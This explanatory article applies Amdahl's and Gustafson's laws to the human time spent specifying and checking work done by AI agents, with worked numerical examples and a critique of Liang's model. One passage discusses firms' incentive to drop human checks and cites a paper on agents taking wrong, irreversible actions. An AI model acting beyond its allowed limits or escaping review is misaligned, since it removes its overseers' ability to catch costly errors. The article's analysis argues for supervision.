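# Amdahl's law and human checkpoints in work delegated to AI agents

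## Amdahl's law and how it is applied to people supervising AI agents

Amdahl's law is a formula in computer engineering for how much faster a job can finish when more processors work on it. Most jobs contain some part that processors cannot split, and that part takes as long with a thousand processors as with one. The law is named after Gene Amdahl, an IBM computer designer who made the argument at a conference in 1967.

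Software developers and researchers now apply Amdahl's law to AI agents, which are programs built on language models that carry out long tasks, such as writing and testing software, with little step-by-step direction. The agents correspond to the processors, and the supervisor's time corresponds to the part of the work that can't be split. The supervisor has to tell the agents what to do and then inspect their results. A checkpoint is any point at which the work stops or waits for the supervisor. If the comparison is sound, checkpoints limit the gain from any number of agents.

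### The argument of 1967

In the 1960s, some computer builders wanted to gain speed by joining many processors together, while Amdahl defended the single fast processor. Amdahl (1967) reported that about 40 percent of the instructions computers executed went to "data management housekeeping", a share that had barely changed in ten years. This housekeeping seemed to be sequential, so extra processors could not speed it up. He thought a machine dedicated to one special purpose might halve the share, but very probably could not cut it to a third. He concluded that this overhead alone would limit a parallel machine to between five and seven times the speed of a sequential one.

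Simple arithmetic reproduces those numbers. Half of 40 percent is 20 percent, and if 20 percent of the work never gets faster, the whole can go at most five times faster. A third of 40 percent is about 13 percent, which gives a limit of 7.5. Amdahl also concluded that effort spent on parallel speed is wasted unless sequential speed improves by nearly as much.

The printed paper contains no equations, but according to HPCwire's *Gene Amdahl A Personal Tribute* (2015), the formula was on the slides for his debate with Daniel Slotnick, who advocated a parallel computer named ILLIAC IV. Amdahl estimated that the operating system would take 25 to 45 percent of that machine's cycles, so 64 processors would yield only a twofold to fourfold gain. Three years later, Willis Ware repeated the formula in a report for the research organization RAND and named it "Amdahl's law".

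Amdahl took a narrower view of his formula. In *Computer Architecture and Amdahl's Law*, Amdahl (2007) recalled that nobody at the debate challenged it, though some thought he had set the parallel share of the work too low. He regarded the formula as an upper limit for a machine with one instruction unit driving many arithmetic units, and held that it did not describe later systems built from many complete computers, each running its own instructions.

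Because of that restriction, the comparison with agents depends on how closely a person directs them. One person dictating every step to several agents looks a lot like the single instruction unit, while agents that follow their own plans for hours between checkpoints look more like the separate computers that Amdahl left out.

### The formula

*Amdahl's law and agentic coding*, by evnm, illustrates the law with a cook who spends 15 minutes chopping vegetables and 45 minutes roasting them. Using pre-cut vegetables reduces the first step to one minute, making it 15 times faster, but dinner still takes 46 minutes instead of 60, a saving of 23 percent. Even if chopping took no time, dinner would take 45 minutes.

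For the general case, define speedup as the time the work took before, divided by the time it takes now. Let the whole job take one unit of time on one processor. Call the part that processors cannot split s, so that the part they can split is 1 − s. With N processors sharing the second part evenly, it takes (1 − s)/N, while the first part still takes s. The new total is s + (1 − s)/N, and so the speedup is

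S = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

As N grows, the term (1 − s)/N shrinks toward zero and S approaches its ceiling of 1/s. S reaches half of that ceiling early, at N = (1 − s)/s, where the two terms in the denominator are equal. After that, the returns fall off quickly.

A processor that works four times as fast counts as four processors, so faster processors leave the maximum speedup at 1/s, just as extra ones do. This matters for agents because many of them already work much faster than people.

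### From processors to agents

Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, matches each term in Amdahl's law to a part of work delegated to AI agents. The agents are the processors, and routine subtasks are the work that can be done in parallel. The serial fraction is the share of decisions that are novel, meaning that the agent cannot reliably predict what the person wants. Liang divides human effort into specifying the task, verifying the work, correcting errors, and breaking the task into pieces small enough for agents to handle.

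Liang counts decisions, while Mathews (2026), writing for the software company Electric in *Amdahl's law for AI agents*, uses time. Mathews defines H as the fraction of a workflow that requires human judgment, and includes every moment when the system has to wait for a person. These waits include clarifying questions (such as which of two dashboards the person meant), approvals, rounds of review, and matters of taste, where the output is technically correct but feels wrong. The maximum speedup is then 1/H. If human judgment takes 40 percent of the workflow, better agents can make it at most 2.5 times faster, and at 5 percent the limit is 20 times.

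The two lists overlap enough that two quantities, specification time and checking time, cover both. Specification time is the human time spent saying what an agent should do, including answering its questions and breaking up the task. Checking time is the human time spent inspecting the output and deciding whether to accept it. Corrections involve both, since the person has to find the error and then explain it. Specification time and checking time together make up the human share, which takes the place of s, and the agents' execution of the task is the parallel part.

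### A 40-hour project

Suppose a project takes one person 40 hours. Specifying it takes 2 hours, checking the result takes another 2, and the remaining 36 hours are work that agents can do. The human share is 4/40, so s = 0.1. Suppose also that each agent works at the person's speed and the 36 hours divide evenly among any number of agents.

| Agents | Elapsed time | Speedup | Human part of the elapsed time |
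|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 hours | 1 | 10% |
| 9 | 8 hours | 5 | 50% |
| 36 | 5 hours | 8 | 80% |
| 360 | 4.1 hours | 9.8 | 98% |
| No limit | 4 hours | 10 | 100% |

Suppose a project takes 40 hours, and 4 of those hours are work that only a person can do. Nine agents finish the other 36 hours of work in 4 hours, so the project takes 8 hours in total and is five times faster. With 36 agents it takes 5 hours, and with 360 agents it takes only 54 minutes less than that. No number of agents can make the project more than ten times faster, because the person's part still takes 4 hours.

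The last column is easy to misread. The s in the formula is a share of the *original* working time, before any agents were used. A manager who studies the project with 36 agents at work will find that people account for 80 percent of the elapsed time, and might conclude that the maximum speedup is 1/0.8, or 1.25. That number is correct for the gain still available, from 5 hours down to 4, but it leaves out the eightfold speedup already achieved.

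Mathews describes how this feels to the reviewer. Half an hour of review is barely noticeable when the agent needs two hours for its research, but when the agent needs thirty seconds, the reviewer holds everything up. The review now takes a larger share of the total time, even though it takes no longer than before. Reports that people have "become the bottleneck" are therefore what the formula predicts for any team that uses fast agents, and they do not show the maximum possible speedup.

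### Three measures of gain

Speedup concerns elapsed time, the clock time from the start of a piece of work to its acceptance. A firm might also care about throughput, which is the amount of work accepted per unit of time, and human hours per unit of output, which is the total time people spend per accepted piece.

Throughput can rise and human hours per project can fall even when no project finishes sooner. With a single agent, the same project needs 2 hours of specifying, 36 of execution and 2 of checking, so it takes 40 hours and the speedup is exactly 1. But the person is busy for only 4 of those hours. With perfect scheduling, they could keep ten such projects going at once, each with its own agent, and accept one every 4 hours on average. Throughput would then be ten times higher, and human hours per project would fall from 40 to 4. This greatly benefits the firm that pays the salaries,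 but not a client waiting for one particular project.

Adding a second reviewer, by contrast, shortens the project without reducing the human time it takes. If two people split the 2 hours of checking, the project finishes an hour earlier but takes the same amount of human time, or slightly more, since both have to understand it. Liang finds a similar gap between clock time and human effort in a model of whole teams. Clock time can grow with only the square root of a task's size, while total human effort grows in direct proportion to it. A task a hundred times larger would take ten times as long and require a hundred times as much human work.

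In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that by August 2026, interactive agents at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, worked 6 hours for every hour employees worked. They identify human attention as the bottleneck. The speedup at a workplace can't be worked out from this ratio alone. In the 40-hour project, agents work 9 hours for every human hour whether there is one agent or 360, but the speedup is 1 with one agent and 9.8 with 360.

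The time agents spend idle is another poor guide. *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that 80 percent of the delays in Claude sessions come from agents waiting for human input. This is a share of the delays, not of all working time, so it cannot be used as s. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) notes that Anthropic's agents spend more time waiting for people than working, and that the study does not discuss whether keeping them busy matters to the business. Keeping them busy may not matter much. With 36 agents on the 40-hour project, each agent works only one hour in five, and that is still the faster arrangement. Whether the idle time is wasteful depends on how much an idle agent costs.

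### Why the ceiling bears on agents' freedom

If human time sets the ceiling on speedup, firms can raise it by using less human time, which gives them a reason to let agents do more without asking. A firm with 36 agents on the 40-hour project can save at most one more hour by adding agents, but dropping the check saves two hours and raises the ceiling from 10 to 20. That check may be what catches a serious mistake. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that agents can take wrong actions with costly or irreversible consequences, that testing before release cannot cover every sequence of actions, and that reviewing outputs alone does not reliably catch the errors. The paper calls for supervision while the agent is running, which would in many cases take more human time than a final check. There is some evidence of movement the other way. Anthropic found that the longest one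 in a thousand turns by its coding agent, Claude Code, went from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. Nearly every percentile below the 99th stayed about the same, so the change was confined to the most ambitious users.

### What the formula takes for granted

The algebra of Amdahl's law is correct, but whether the law describes a person supervising a team of agents depends on four assumptions, each of which has been disputed.

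Amdahl's law assumes that the amount of work stays fixed. In *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, Gustafson (1988) pointed out that the formula treats the parallel part as independent of the number of processors, which he thought was almost never true in practice. The same objection applied to agents is that people who have more of them will take on more work instead of finishing the same work sooner.

Another limit is that one person supervises all the agents. *The Orchestration Tax is You*, by the software engineer Osmani, compares the developer's judgment to a lock that only one process can hold at a time, so starting eight agents only lengthens the queue for it. A counterargument is that several people can share the review.

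Applying the law this way also assumes that the human share stays the same as agents improve and multiply. Mathews, who otherwise accepts the law, does not believe this. The share could grow, since a larger volume of output may need more reading. The hope is that larger tasks between checkpoints, along with automated checks, can shrink it.

Finally, the formula assumes that the person and the agents take turns, each idle while the other works. The ten overlapping projects above break this assumption, so a queue in front of a busy reviewer, or a bottleneck in a production line, may be a better model than a serial fraction.

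## The case that human time sets a ceiling more agents cannot lift

Several of the people who argue for a ceiling run many agents themselves. Their first point is that starting an agent takes one typed sentence, while finishing its work takes much longer because someone has to check the result and reconcile it with the other agents' changes. Osmani therefore compares the developer to a lock, since agents can all write code at once but have to take turns whenever the work needs someone who understands the whole system.

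Osmani thinks most developers can properly review the work of only a few agents. A developer who comes back to an agent after working on something else has to recall what it was doing, which takes minutes and never quite succeeds. With five agents, the developer has to do this five times, and also worries somewhat about which agent is going wrong. Developers who push through end up reviewing carelessly, or accepting code because they no longer have the attention to form an opinion about it. The ceiling is easy to miss because output can keep rising after real checking has stopped.

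The problem also arises outside programming. In *The Human Is the New Bottleneck*, Danjou describes running a company with five to twenty agents at once, most of them doing marketing, sales, personnel and data work. Each agent finishes in a couple of minutes and then needs a decision. Danjou can manage about six on a good day. With more than that, Danjou starts to forget what the agents are working on and to approve sales emails without reading them.

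Danjou also makes an exception for long mechanical jobs, which can run for hours and take almost no attention. Design and exploration take much more, because a choice comes up every few minutes, and agents that work twice as fast come back with choices twice as often. If that is right, the same person faces a high ceiling on some work and a low one on other work, and a single figure for a firm would average over both. Mathews expects the low-ceiling work to dominate over time. Better models reduce the time spent on clarification and checking, so matters of taste and novel decisions become a growing share of what people still do.

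### Responsibility as a reason for human time

Armin Ronacher, who created the web framework Flask, gives a different reason why people stay in the process. In *The Final Bottleneck* (2026), he observes that writing code used to take longer than reviewing it, so no team ever felt that it should program more slowly. Now reviewing takes longer. When he wrote, the open-source agent project OpenClaw had more than 2,500 proposed changes waiting, and on projects like it many proposals go out of date before anyone can accept them.

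Ronacher expects machines to review code too, so that anything a person sees will already have passed the toughest review a machine can give. He thinks people will still be needed, because machines can't be accountable, and if people are accountable instead, they need to be able to understand what the machines produce. Better agents would weaken this argument less than the argument from errors, because even if agents made no mistakes for people to catch, someone would still have to be accountable for the result.

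That may take little time, since executives answer for plenty of work they have never inspected. Ronacher raises this possibility himself with the example of textile mills, where responsibility for a bad piece of cloth passed from the weaver to the factory, which just replaced it. He allows that accountability might move upward in software too, though he doesn't see how. Despite his essay's title, he writes that review is "not the final bottleneck". The essay therefore supports a ceiling under present arrangements but leaves open whether it will last.

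The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan expects a human bottleneck to remain even if AI does every task that anyone can specify. People would do the work between the tasks, which is essential but hard to formalize. He thinks this is good because it keeps people in control. He asks for enough points of oversight in the process as a whole, not a person in the loop on every task. That position allows for a very small human share, and so a high ceiling.

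### The work that delegation creates

Amdahl's formula is generous to agents in one respect. With a single processor the speedup is exactly 1, and it can never fall lower, because the formula charges nothing for dividing up the job. Delegation isn't free. A person working alone rarely writes out requirements that they already have in their head, and doesn't need to reconstruct the reasoning behind their own work before trusting it. A formula that counts this extra work is

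Speedup = solo time / (specification + checking + execution/N)

where specification and checking are the human hours under delegation, including any that the person working alone would never have spent. Execution is the time one agent would need, and N is the number of agents.

Execution takes 36 hours of the 40-hour project. If writing everything down raises specification from 2 hours to 6, and reading unfamiliar work raises checking from 2 hours to 10, the human part grows from 4 hours to 16. The ceiling on speedup then drops from 10 times to 2.5. With a single agent working at the person's speed, the project would take 52 hours instead of 40.

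Osmani's point about returning to each agent suggests a different kind of extra human work, which grows with the number of agents. The last column of the table keeps specification and checking at 2 hours each but adds 15 minutes of human time per agent.

| Agents | Speedup with no extra human work | With 12 extra hours in total | With 15 extra minutes per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
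| 2 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 12 | 5.7 | 2.1 | 4.0 |
| 36 | 8.0 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| 360 | 9.8 | 2.5 | 0.4 |

The fixed overhead lowers the ceiling on speedup, while the overhead per agent means that adding agents eventually slows the project down. The speedup peaks at 12 agents, and with 360 the project takes 94 hours, more than twice as long as one person would need alone. The quarter of an hour per agent is an invented number, but any positive overhead per agent produces a peak somewhere. This is a stronger conclusion than Amdahl's, because in his formula an extra processor at worst does nothing.

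This overhead matters most for small tasks. If a person can fix a fault in ten minutes, but needs eight minutes to describe it to an agent and five to check the repair, adding more agents cannot save that person time. Delegation saves time only when specifying and checking the work together take less time than doing it.

### Liang's model of human effort

Liang tries to show that the time people spend on a task keeps pace with its size, however good the agents become. Liang's model treats a task as a series of E decisions and adds up the time a person spends specifying, checking, correcting and dividing up the work.

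The person has to specify only what the agent can't infer from the information it already has. If ν is the novelty fraction, the share of decisions that are novel, then specification takes νE units of effort, where one unit is roughly the effort a person needs to make one decision without an agent.

Checking comes next. A task with more decisions produces more output, so inspecting any fixed share of it takes time in proportion to E. Liang writes this time as c_v times E, where c_v is lower if the person trusts the agent more.

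For correction, Liang models the agent's path as a random walk in which every step adds a small random error. After E steps, the agent is typically about σ√E from the intended path, where σ is the size of the error at each step. To keep the agent within a tolerance δ, the person has to intervene about every δ²/σ² steps. With an error of 0.1 and a tolerance of 1, that means every 100 steps, and halving the error would lengthen the interval to 400. But the interval doesn't depend on the length of the task, so a task twice as long still needs twice as many interventions.

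Liang gives decomposition, the dividing up of the task, a constant cost per decision too, without deriving it. Total human effort is then

H = (ν + c_v + c_c + c_d) × E

where c_c and c_d are the costs of correction and decomposition per decision. If one person does all the human work and the agents' own time is negligible, the ceiling on speedup is 1 divided by the sum in brackets. The ceiling is the same for a small task as for an enormous one. Better agents can reduce the sum, and Liang says that cutting it from 1 to 0.1 would be a huge gain, but twice the task would still take twice the effort.

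### Liang's numbers worked by hand

The paper's simulations are simple enough to check by hand. In the low-novelty setting, 10 percent of decisions are novel and each takes one unit of human effort to specify, an average of 0.1 units per decision. Checking adds 0.05. The agent gets 30 percent of novel decisions and 95 percent of routine ones right, so it makes 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.115 errors per decision. Each error takes two units to correct. The total is 0.1 + 0.05 + 2 × 0.115 = 0.38 units of human effort per decision, close to the 0.377 in Liang's simulation.

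The same arithmetic reproduces the other three settings. The stronger agent in the last row gets 70 percent of novel decisions and 99 percent of routine ones right, and catches 80 percent of its own errors. None of the settings includes decomposition.

| Setting | Specification | Checking | Correction | Total | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% novel | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.38 | 2.6 |
| 30% novel | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.49 | 0.84 | 1.2 |
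| 80% novel | 0.80 | 0.05 | 1.14 | 1.99 | 0.5 |
| 30% novel, stronger agent | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 2.8 |

In the third row, delegating the work takes the person twice as long as doing it. Liang uses this possibility to explain why experienced developers were slower with early-2025 AI tools in a randomized trial by the research group METR.

Correction makes up more than half of the effort in each of the first three rows, even though the paper is about novelty. The stronger agent nearly eliminates correction, and the remaining effort is almost all specification. As Liang's argument implies, no further gain in accuracy can raise the ceiling above 3.3 as long as 30 percent of decisions are novel.

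This result assumes that the novelty fraction stays fixed as the agent improves, but a better agent might be better at predicting what the person wants. Another of Liang's simulations varies this fraction. Human effort falls from 1.05 units per decision when the agent can infer nothing about what the person wants to 0.06 units when it can infer 99 percent, and the ceiling rises to about 17. Five-sixths of the remaining effort is checking. Effort is still proportional to the size of the task, but a firm would care much more about the drop in effort per decision.

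The simulations can't show that the proportionality is real. Liang ran 50 trials at each of nine task sizes, from 10 decisions to 5,000, and found that effort grew as E to a power between 0.999 and 1.004. But the program draws every decision independently, with the same odds and the same amounts of effort, so doubling the number of decisions must double the average effort. Liang acknowledges that the simulations do not prove the model and calls the linear total "essentially bookkeeping".

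### Reliability over many steps

In a second argument for regular human checks, Liang borrows the phrase "march of nines" from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. If each of a task's E steps succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that all of them succeed is p^E. An agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time completes 100 steps without error only 36.6 percent of the time. At 95 percent per step, the figure is 0.6 percent.

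A person can prevent this by checking the work before the risk builds up. Suppose each stretch between checks should have at least an 80 percent chance of containing no error. If each step has a 99 percent chance of success, 22 steps in a row succeed 80.2 percent of the time and 23 succeed 79.4 percent, so the person has to check every 22 steps. With a 95 percent chance, the person has to check every 4 steps. A 1,000-step task would need about 45 checks in the first case and 250 in the second, and a task twice as long would need twice as many.

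This is correct for an agent of fixed reliability. Liang then argues that better agents won't help much, because each additional nine (from 99 percent to 99.9, for example) takes about as much engineering effort as the last, so the frequency of checks falls only logarithmically with capability. The formula does not support this, since at 99.9 percent per step the interval is 223 steps, ten times longer than at 99 percent. If every nine takes the same effort, each one multiplies the interval by ten, which is a large gain for the work involved.

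The formula also assumes that each wrong step is permanent unless a person catches it. An agent that gets 99 percent of steps right and repairs four-fifths of its own mistakes leaves an error in 0.2 percent of steps. It would complete 100 steps successfully 82 percent of the time, compared with 37 percent if it repaired none of its mistakes.

A defender of the ceiling can reply that checking less often doesn't necessarily reduce the time a person spends checking. If the person has to read all 223 steps at the end of a stretch, they read just as much as they would have in ten shorter sittings. The longer interval saves human time only if the time a check takes grows more slowly than the amount of work it covers.

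### Whether effort must be proportional or constant

Liang claims that human effort either grows in proportion to the size of the task or stays constant. Under the model's assumptions, Liang says, effort stays proportional unless all four terms in the sum are zero, so even a decent agent can't reduce the growth to something like the square root of task size.

The algebra is correct, but the result follows immediately from treating the four terms as constants. It also describes how human effort grows, and gives little information about how much effort is needed. If the four terms summed to 0.001, a task of 1,000 decisions would take the person as much effort as one ordinary decision. Liang would still class that effort as proportional, though most managers would call the task automated. Liang describes the missing middle as the model's sharpest prediction and the one most likely to be wrong.

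The result depends on five assumptions. The first is that decisions are independent, so each needs its own instruction. But decisions in real tasks form a hierarchy, so telling an agent once that a report is for schoolchildren settles hundreds of later choices about wording. Liang replies that hierarchy reduces specification by a constant factor, possibly a large one, and that what remains still grows almost in proportion to the size of the task. Liang does not properly derive this, and elsewhere accepts that hierarchy could create a middle case.

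The second assumption is that each decision is either novel or routine. Liang concedes that many fall in between, with the agent guessing right perhaps 70 percent of the time. This objection weakens the argument least, because if each decision has a fixed chance of needing the person, the expected number of times the person is needed still grows in proportion to the number of decisions.

Third, tests and formal proofs can replace much of the inspection that Liang assumes a person has to do. Mathews reports that an agent at Electric made a change across 67 files in 20 to 30 minutes, and a suite of automated tests did the checking that would otherwise have taken a person hours. Luu's *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding* describes a workflow with heavy testing and no review that produced better code than any review-based workflow Luu had seen. Liang accepts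 that checking can take a constant amount of human time in such cases, but points out that the person would still have to specify what they want, even with a test for correct output.

The fourth assumption is that people know what they want before the work starts. In exploratory work, they often find out by reacting to partial results. This strengthens Liang's case because they then have to keep looking at the results. An agent that pursued its own goals would need no specification, but Liang leaves that possibility out of the model.

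The last assumption is that the agent doesn't learn during the task, and Liang considers this the most likely to fail. Suppose the chance that a decision needs the person falls as 1/t, where t counts the decisions made so far. A task of 1,000 decisions would then need the person about 7.5 times, and a task of 10,000 about 9.8 times. If the chance fell more slowly, as 1/√t, the tasks would need the person about 62 and 199 times, which is the square-root growth that the model rules out. Total effort would grow this slowly only if checking also shrank in a similar way.

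In March 2026 Liang wrote that no existing system learned like this, because agents add to their working context during a task without changing their underlying weights. Requiring a change in weights may be too strict a test, because an agent that has an answer in its context, such as the client's preference for metric units, doesn't need to ask again. One could count an agent's questions over a long task to see whether they become less frequent.

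A deeper difficulty is that Liang defines novelty by what the agent can't predict, so whether a task counts as routine or novel depends on how often the person had to step in. Liang's reading of the METR trial has this problem because it infers high novelty from the slowdown without measuring novelty separately. *AI's most important number has never been measured*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, discusses the same unmeasured quantity for whole professions, such as medicine.

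Liang's best argument that the fraction will stay above zero doesn't depend on the mathematics. Suppose someone gives an agent $10,000 and tells it to build an app that brings in $100,000 a year. They may not want an app that is barely legal, collapses after six months, or serves a market they can't support, but they may not think of these objections until the agent proposes such an app. Each objection adds to the specification, and Liang expects more of them as the work gets more complicated. A person who really has no such preferences escapes the ceiling, because their effort stays constant at one sentence of instruction and an easy check of the result. Someone who has preferences but never looks also escapes it, but may end up with the barely legal app.

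## Doing more work instead of finishing the same work sooner

The ceiling of 10 on the 40-hour project assumes that the firm wants only that one project. In 1988 John Gustafson, a computer scientist at Sandia National Laboratories, objected to the same assumption in Amdahl's law. Researchers who get a bigger computer usually use a finer grid or more time steps and let the program run for about as long as before, rather than rerun their old simulation to get the answer sooner. Gustafson therefore held the running time fixed and let the size of the problem grow.

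On a machine with 1,024 processors, John Gustafson's group reached speedups of 1,021 for stresses in a beam, 1,020 for surface waves and 1,016 for an unstable fluid flow. He put the serial part of these programs at 0.4 to 0.8 percent, for which Amdahl's formula allows speedups of only about 110 to 200.

### Scaled speedup

Let the run on N processors take one unit of time, and let s now stand for the share of *that* run in which only one processor can work. During the remaining 1 − s, all N processors are busy. A single processor would have to do all their work itself, which would take (1 − s)N, and the serial part would take it s as before. The speedup is therefore

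Scaled speedup = s + (1 − s)N

This is Gustafson's law, though Gustafson credited the formula to Edwin Barsis, a colleague at Sandia. The speedup has no upper limit, since each extra processor adds another 1 − s to it.

With 36 agents and s = 0.1, the scaled speedup is 0.1 + 0.9 × 36 = 32.5. A person spends 4 hours specifying and checking, and 36 agents work for 36 hours each, so the work takes 40 hours, as long as the original project took one person. One person doing all of it alone would need those 4 hours plus the agents' 1,296, or 1,300 hours, which is 32.5 times as long. Amdahl's formula gave a speedup of 8 for the same number of agents.

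### Why the two laws agree

In Amdahl's formula, s is a share of the working time before anyone used agents, while in Gustafson's it is a share of the time with them. In the enlarged project, the person's 4 hours are 10 percent of the 40 elapsed hours but only 0.3 percent of the 1,300 hours of work. Amdahl's formula with s = 4/1,300 and 36 agents also gives a speedup of 32.5.

The conversion also works in the other direction. In the original project with 36 agents, the human part took 80 percent of the elapsed time. With s = 0.8, Gustafson's formula gives a speedup of 0.8 + 0.2 × 36 = 8, the same as Amdahl's law.

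Shi (1996), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law*, showed that the laws are one formula written in two ways, and that Gustafson himself had confused the two serial shares. His 0.4 to 0.8 percent were shares of the parallel run's time. As shares of the time on one processor, they are about a thousand times smaller, and Amdahl's formula then predicts speedups of 1,016 to 1,020, very close to what Sandia measured. *Modernizing Amdahl's Law* (2026) gives a general formula for converting Gustafson's s into an Amdahl share, s / (s + (1 − s)N). That share shrinks as N grows because only the parallel work grows.

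The two laws use the same arithmetic but differ in their assumption about what people do with extra capacity. Under either law, a client who wants only the original project still waits 5 hours with 36 agents.

There may also not be 36 times as much work to do. Juurlink and Meenderinck (2012), in *Amdahl's Law for Predicting the Future of Multicores Considered Harmful*, call Amdahl's assumption too pessimistic and Gustafson's too optimistic, since even video resolution won't increase forever. They suggest something in between, such as parallel work that grows with the square root of the number of processors. With 36 agents, that means six times the agent work, or 216 hours. The project would take 4 + 216/36 = 10 hours, compared with 220 for one person, a speedup of 22.

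### Gustafson's law and coding agents

In January 2026, Lorin Hochstein applied Gustafson's reply to coding agents in the Surfing Complexity blog post *Amdahl, Gustafson, coding agents, and you*. Hochstein expects programmers to use agents to do more work, instead of the same work with fewer resources, because of the "law of stretched systems". This principle, from research on how people operate complex technology, holds that people always end up running a system at its full capacity. By this principle, someone who saves an hour with an agent will soon have another task to fill it.

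Hochstein then returns to Amdahl's law, arguing that coordinating agents takes continuous human effort and that firms will keep adding agents until that effort becomes the bottleneck. Steve Yegge's Gas Town project is an experiment in having agents coordinate one another, but Hochstein doubts that it will free human engineers from this work in the foreseeable future. On this account, doing more work brings a firm up to the limit set by human coordination but not past it.

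### Evidence that agents do work nobody would have done

Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. Respondents estimated that 27 percent of the work they did with Claude would not have happened without it. Examples included interactive dashboards, documentation, extra tests, and experiments that would not have been worth doing by hand. They also reported spending slightly less time on most kinds of task while producing considerably more, which is roughly the pattern Gustafson described.

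Anthropic also classified records of its staff's Claude Code sessions, drawing on 200,000 from February and August 2025. It categorized 8.6 percent of the tasks as "papercuts", small annoyances that people would normally leave alone. This supports the survey a little because it doesn't rely on memory. But a classifier can only identify tasks that look minor, so it can't establish that nobody would have done them otherwise.

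The 27 percent is a counterfactual estimate by employees of Anthropic, which sells Claude, and their answers weren't anonymous. Anthropic recruited 68 respondents through posts in internal chat channels and 64 more by messaging 207 people directly, so keen users of Claude may have been more likely to reply. The models they used are also well over a year old.

Even at face value, the figure implies a modest expansion. If 27 percent of the assisted work was new, the total was 1/0.73, or 1.37, times what it would otherwise have been. Gustafson's formula gives 32.5 only if agent work grows 36-fold. These engineers ran a few agents at a time, too few for that much growth to be expected. Even so, most of what they gave Claude was work they would have done anyway.

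METR (2026) found signs of a larger share when it analyzed Claude Code sessions by seven of its technical staff in January 2026. It asked one of them about eight pull requests, which are proposed changes to code. About three and a half of the eight would not have happened without AI, and they made up 47 percent of the time all eight would have taken by hand. Eight changes by one person are too few for a general estimate.

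Developers' choice of tasks also affected one of METR's experiments. METR (2026) paid open-source developers $50 an hour to work on tasks they chose, and 30 to 50 percent of them said they had held some tasks back because they didn't want to do them without AI. They might still have done those tasks without AI if they had to. But an experiment that compares the same tasks with and without AI will tend to miss work that exists only because of AI, and Gustafson's argument depends on that work.

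### When human time grows with the work

In the enlarged project, the person still spent 4 hours specifying and checking, although the agents did 36 times as much work. Gustafson had some reason to assume that this kind of fixed time wouldn't grow in simulations, because loading a program takes about as long for a fine grid as for a coarse one. But when agents produce more output, there is usually more to check.

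To see how much this matters, let one unit of work be the original project, and let W be the number of units. Execution takes 36 × W hours for one agent. Suppose human time is 4 × W^a hours, where the exponent a describes how fast it grows. One person working alone would need the sum of the two. With unlimited agents only the human time remains, so the ceiling is

(4 × W^a + 36 × W) / (4 × W^a) = 1 + 9 × W^(1 − a)

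| Growth of human time | Human hours for 100 units | Ceiling, 1 unit | Ceiling, 10 units | Ceiling, 100 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0 | 4 | 10 | 91 | 901 |
| a = 0.5 | 40 | 10 | 29 | 91 |
| a = 1 | 400 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| a = 1.2 | 1,005 | 10 | 6.7 | 4.6 |

Gustafson's reply works only where human time grows more slowly than the amount of work. If human time doesn't grow at all, the ceiling rises with the amount of work, as Gustafson's law implies. If human time grows with the square root of the work, the ceiling still rises, but more slowly. If human time grows in proportion to the work (a = 1), as Liang claims human effort does, the ceiling stays at 10 however much work the firm takes on.

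A person with 40 hours a week for specifying and checking, and as many agents as they like, can finish 100 units a week if a = 0.5, but only 10 if a = 1. Ten units a week is the same tenfold rise in throughput that ten overlapping projects gave.

Schryen (2022), in *Speedup and efficiency of computational parallelization*, models serial and parallel work that grow at different rates and finds the same pattern. If adding processors keeps shortening the parallel part, speedup grows without limit when parallel work grows faster, levels off when both grow at the same rate, and falls toward 1 when serial work grows faster. Schryen notes that few earlier models let the serial part grow at all.

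In *IPSO*, Li, Duan and colleagues found that the serial part of the work does grow in jobs such as sorting a large data set across many servers. One machine has to merge the results, and more data means more to merge. Speedup can then level off even when the job grows with the number of servers, as Gustafson recommended. A person who checks and combines the work of many agents is more like that merging step than like loading a program.

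### Which kinds of work fit which case

The clearest example of *a* near 0 is a single instruction that covers thousands of similar edits, such as replacing an outdated function throughout a large program. The person decides once what the replacement should be, and automated tests check the result. Liang accepts that human effort can stay constant for such routine restructuring, and that Gustafson's reply holds when agents take on more routine problems in the same time.

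Exceptions that need a person limit how far the speedup can grow. Suppose there are 10,000 edits that would take 5 minutes each by hand, and a person spends 4 hours on the instruction and then 5 minutes on each of the 1 percent that go wrong. That takes about 12 hours of human time, compared with 837 for writing the instruction and making every edit by hand, so the speedup is at most 68. As the number of edits grows, this ceiling approaches 100 but never exceeds it, because the time spent on exceptions grows in proportion to the work.

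Translating a long technical manual might fall in the middle. The translator settles most of the terminology in the early chapters, so later chapters raise fewer new questions, and checking a sample of their pages may be enough. If the translator has to read every page, a moves back toward 1.

When many unrelated changes each need reading, a = 1. Understanding a repair to the payment system doesn't help anyone review a new search page. The 2,500 proposed changes waiting at OpenClaw were largely this kind of problem. *When AI writes the code, who reviews it?* (Boonstra, 2026) reports that the bottleneck at Google Cloud moved from writing code to reviewing and integrating it. Work doesn't have to be novel to belong in this group. Liang includes standard reports, because someone has to read each one even if an agent can write it without guidance.

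Human time can grow faster than the work when changes affect one another. Ten changes to the same program make 45 pairs that might conflict, and 100 changes make 4,950. Nobody checks every pair, but the bottom row of the table applies even if a reviewer has to think about only some of them.

### Whether the extra work is worth as much

The 1,300 hours in the scaled speedup are hypothetical. Nobody was going to spend that long doing the work by hand, so 32.5 is a poor measure of what the firm has gained.

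In a note on how AI changes people's choice of tasks, METR (2026) separates the time saved on the tasks people did before AI, the time saved on the tasks they do now, and the gain in value. Amdahl's speedup corresponds to the old tasks and Gustafson's to the new ones. If people divide their time sensibly and know how much AI helps with each task, the gain in value lies between these two speedups.

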